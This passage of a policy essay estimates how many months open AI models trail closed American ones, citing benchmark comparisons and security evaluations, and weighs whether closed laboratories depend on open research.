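| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Computer security | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Computer security | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon's Ergo | General | 177 days |

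The results vary partly because the groups define catching up differently. For each day, Epoch AI finds the most recent closed leader that was not clearly better than that day's best open model, so an open model can count as caught up even if its estimated score is a little lower. When Epoch AI required a higher score, the average lag grew from four months to six.

The measured gap depends even more on the choice of tests. V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier on the tests that DeepSeek published, but about as good as one released eight months earlier on CAISI's tests, some of which were not public. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, on purpose or not. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that testing can overstate the gap, because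 testers often run open models through outside companies whose versions may perform worse than the original.

How Kimi K3 compares with the best American models depends heavily on the test, even when the tests are fair. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, people comparing models on a public site preferred its web page designs to those of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A week later, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the best American models. They also gave it 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, and it never took full control of the program, while the best American models did so in about 20 cases.

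The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation for the gap. American models often refuse to help with attacks, so a model trained on their answers would get few good examples of how to carry one out. This is a guess, and Kimi's developer, Moonshot, may instead have put less work into computer security.

Open models sometimes outperform closed ones. In a November test by an Israeli security firm, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws planted in a set of web applications, more than any of five closed models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The firm tested no Anthropic models, and it ran every model inside its own system of four AI agents, which may suit some models better than others.

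A reasonable estimate of the lag for most of 2026 is four to eight months, with shorter gaps on some public tests. Epoch AI found that Chinese models, open or closed, had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The lag has not shrunk steadily. AISI found a narrower gap than in 2025, but Epoch AI measured four months, slightly more than the three it had measured for the years up to October 2025.

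All these figures might understate the real lag, because laboratories don't always release their best models. And if closed laboratories began to advance three times as fast, a model six months behind them would be missing as much progress as one 18 months behind today.

None of these measurements shows how much open work contributes to AI progress. The best open model could trail by six months whether closed laboratories learn nothing from open research or take half their new ideas from published papers. A ban on publication would slow those laboratories considerably in the second case but not at all in the first. The measured gap is the same in both because it compares models and does not trace where their ideas came from.

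A small gap between open and closed models can be a sign that open developers depend on closed ones. If open developers keep up by distilling closed models, stopping the closed laboratories would soon slow them too. To measure what openness contributes, researchers would need a comparison like the one Iaria and colleagues made for science after 1914, but no one appears to have made one for AI.

### Whether closed laboratories need open work

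The strongest models are closed, so a ban on open models could delay the first transformative system only by depriving laboratories that build closed models of something they need.

The laboratories have taken a great deal from open work. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it for its GPT models. In 2020 OpenAI adopted PyTorch, a free programming toolkit first developed at Facebook, as its standard. That year it trained GPT-3 on a mixture of text, 60 per cent of which came from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. A new restriction can't take any of this away from the laboratories, so its effect on them depends on how much they still need from work that others have yet to publish.

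It is difficult to judge from outside how much closed laboratories gain from open research, because they seldom reveal which published ideas they use. In January 2025, DeepSeek described how it trained its R1 model, and any competitor could have adopted parts of the method without mentioning it. Companies also benefit when outsiders fix bugs in shared software or find weaknesses in their models. They could pay their own staff to do much of this, though probably less well, since outsiders try things that employees would not think of.

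Bostrom gives two reasons why a company might suffer from withholding its research, although he wrote before today's laboratories became so secretive. Companies do original research partly to build the skill to understand and use other people's discoveries, and this skill would be worth less if there were fewer discoveries to read about. Talented researchers also like to publish because it shows potential employers what they can do, so a company that forbids publication may find it harder to hire them, though high salaries have presumably made up for some of this.

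But more openness doesn't always speed up research. Bostrom cites an economic model by Saint-Paul in which a donor gives away inventions and total progress slows, because private companies lose so much profit that they cut their own research by more than the donor adds. If AI worked this way, ending open releases could make transformative AI arrive sooner. That would depend on how many paying customers the closed laboratories won back and whether they spent the added revenue on research.

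AI systems may also reduce the laboratories' need for outside help. Anthropic and OpenAI both report that their models now write much of their code and carry out well-defined research tasks, while people still direct the work. Outsiders can do little to check these reports. Models that can run experiments also may not be able to come up with an advance as important as the transformer.

The formula for lost research effort gives a rough estimate of how automation could change the delay. Suppose outsiders now supply 30 per cent of the effort that advances the frontier and closed laboratories supply the rest. With *L* at 0.5, losing the outsiders would make five years of work take six. If AI doubled the laboratories' effort, the outsiders' share would fall to about 18 per cent, and losing them would cause a delay of six months. But outside researchers can use AI too, including open models, so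 their share might fall less or not at all. The laboratories still have far more chips on which to run AI researchers.

If transformative AI is only a few years away, closed laboratories could probably reach it without further open work. They have the existing literature, most of the computing power and thousands of trained people. Repeating one another's experiments would delay them, but probably by no more than a year or two. If transformative AI is decades away, the delay would be more serious. Most of the researchers they will need have yet to be trained, and students learn the field largely from published papers and models they can take apart. An idea they need could also come from almost anywhere, including a university that a restriction had cut off.

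A restricting actor that wanted to reach transformative AI first would have little reason to stop others from publishing before then. It could keep reading their work while hiding its own, and try to shut down open research only when it no longer needed their work.
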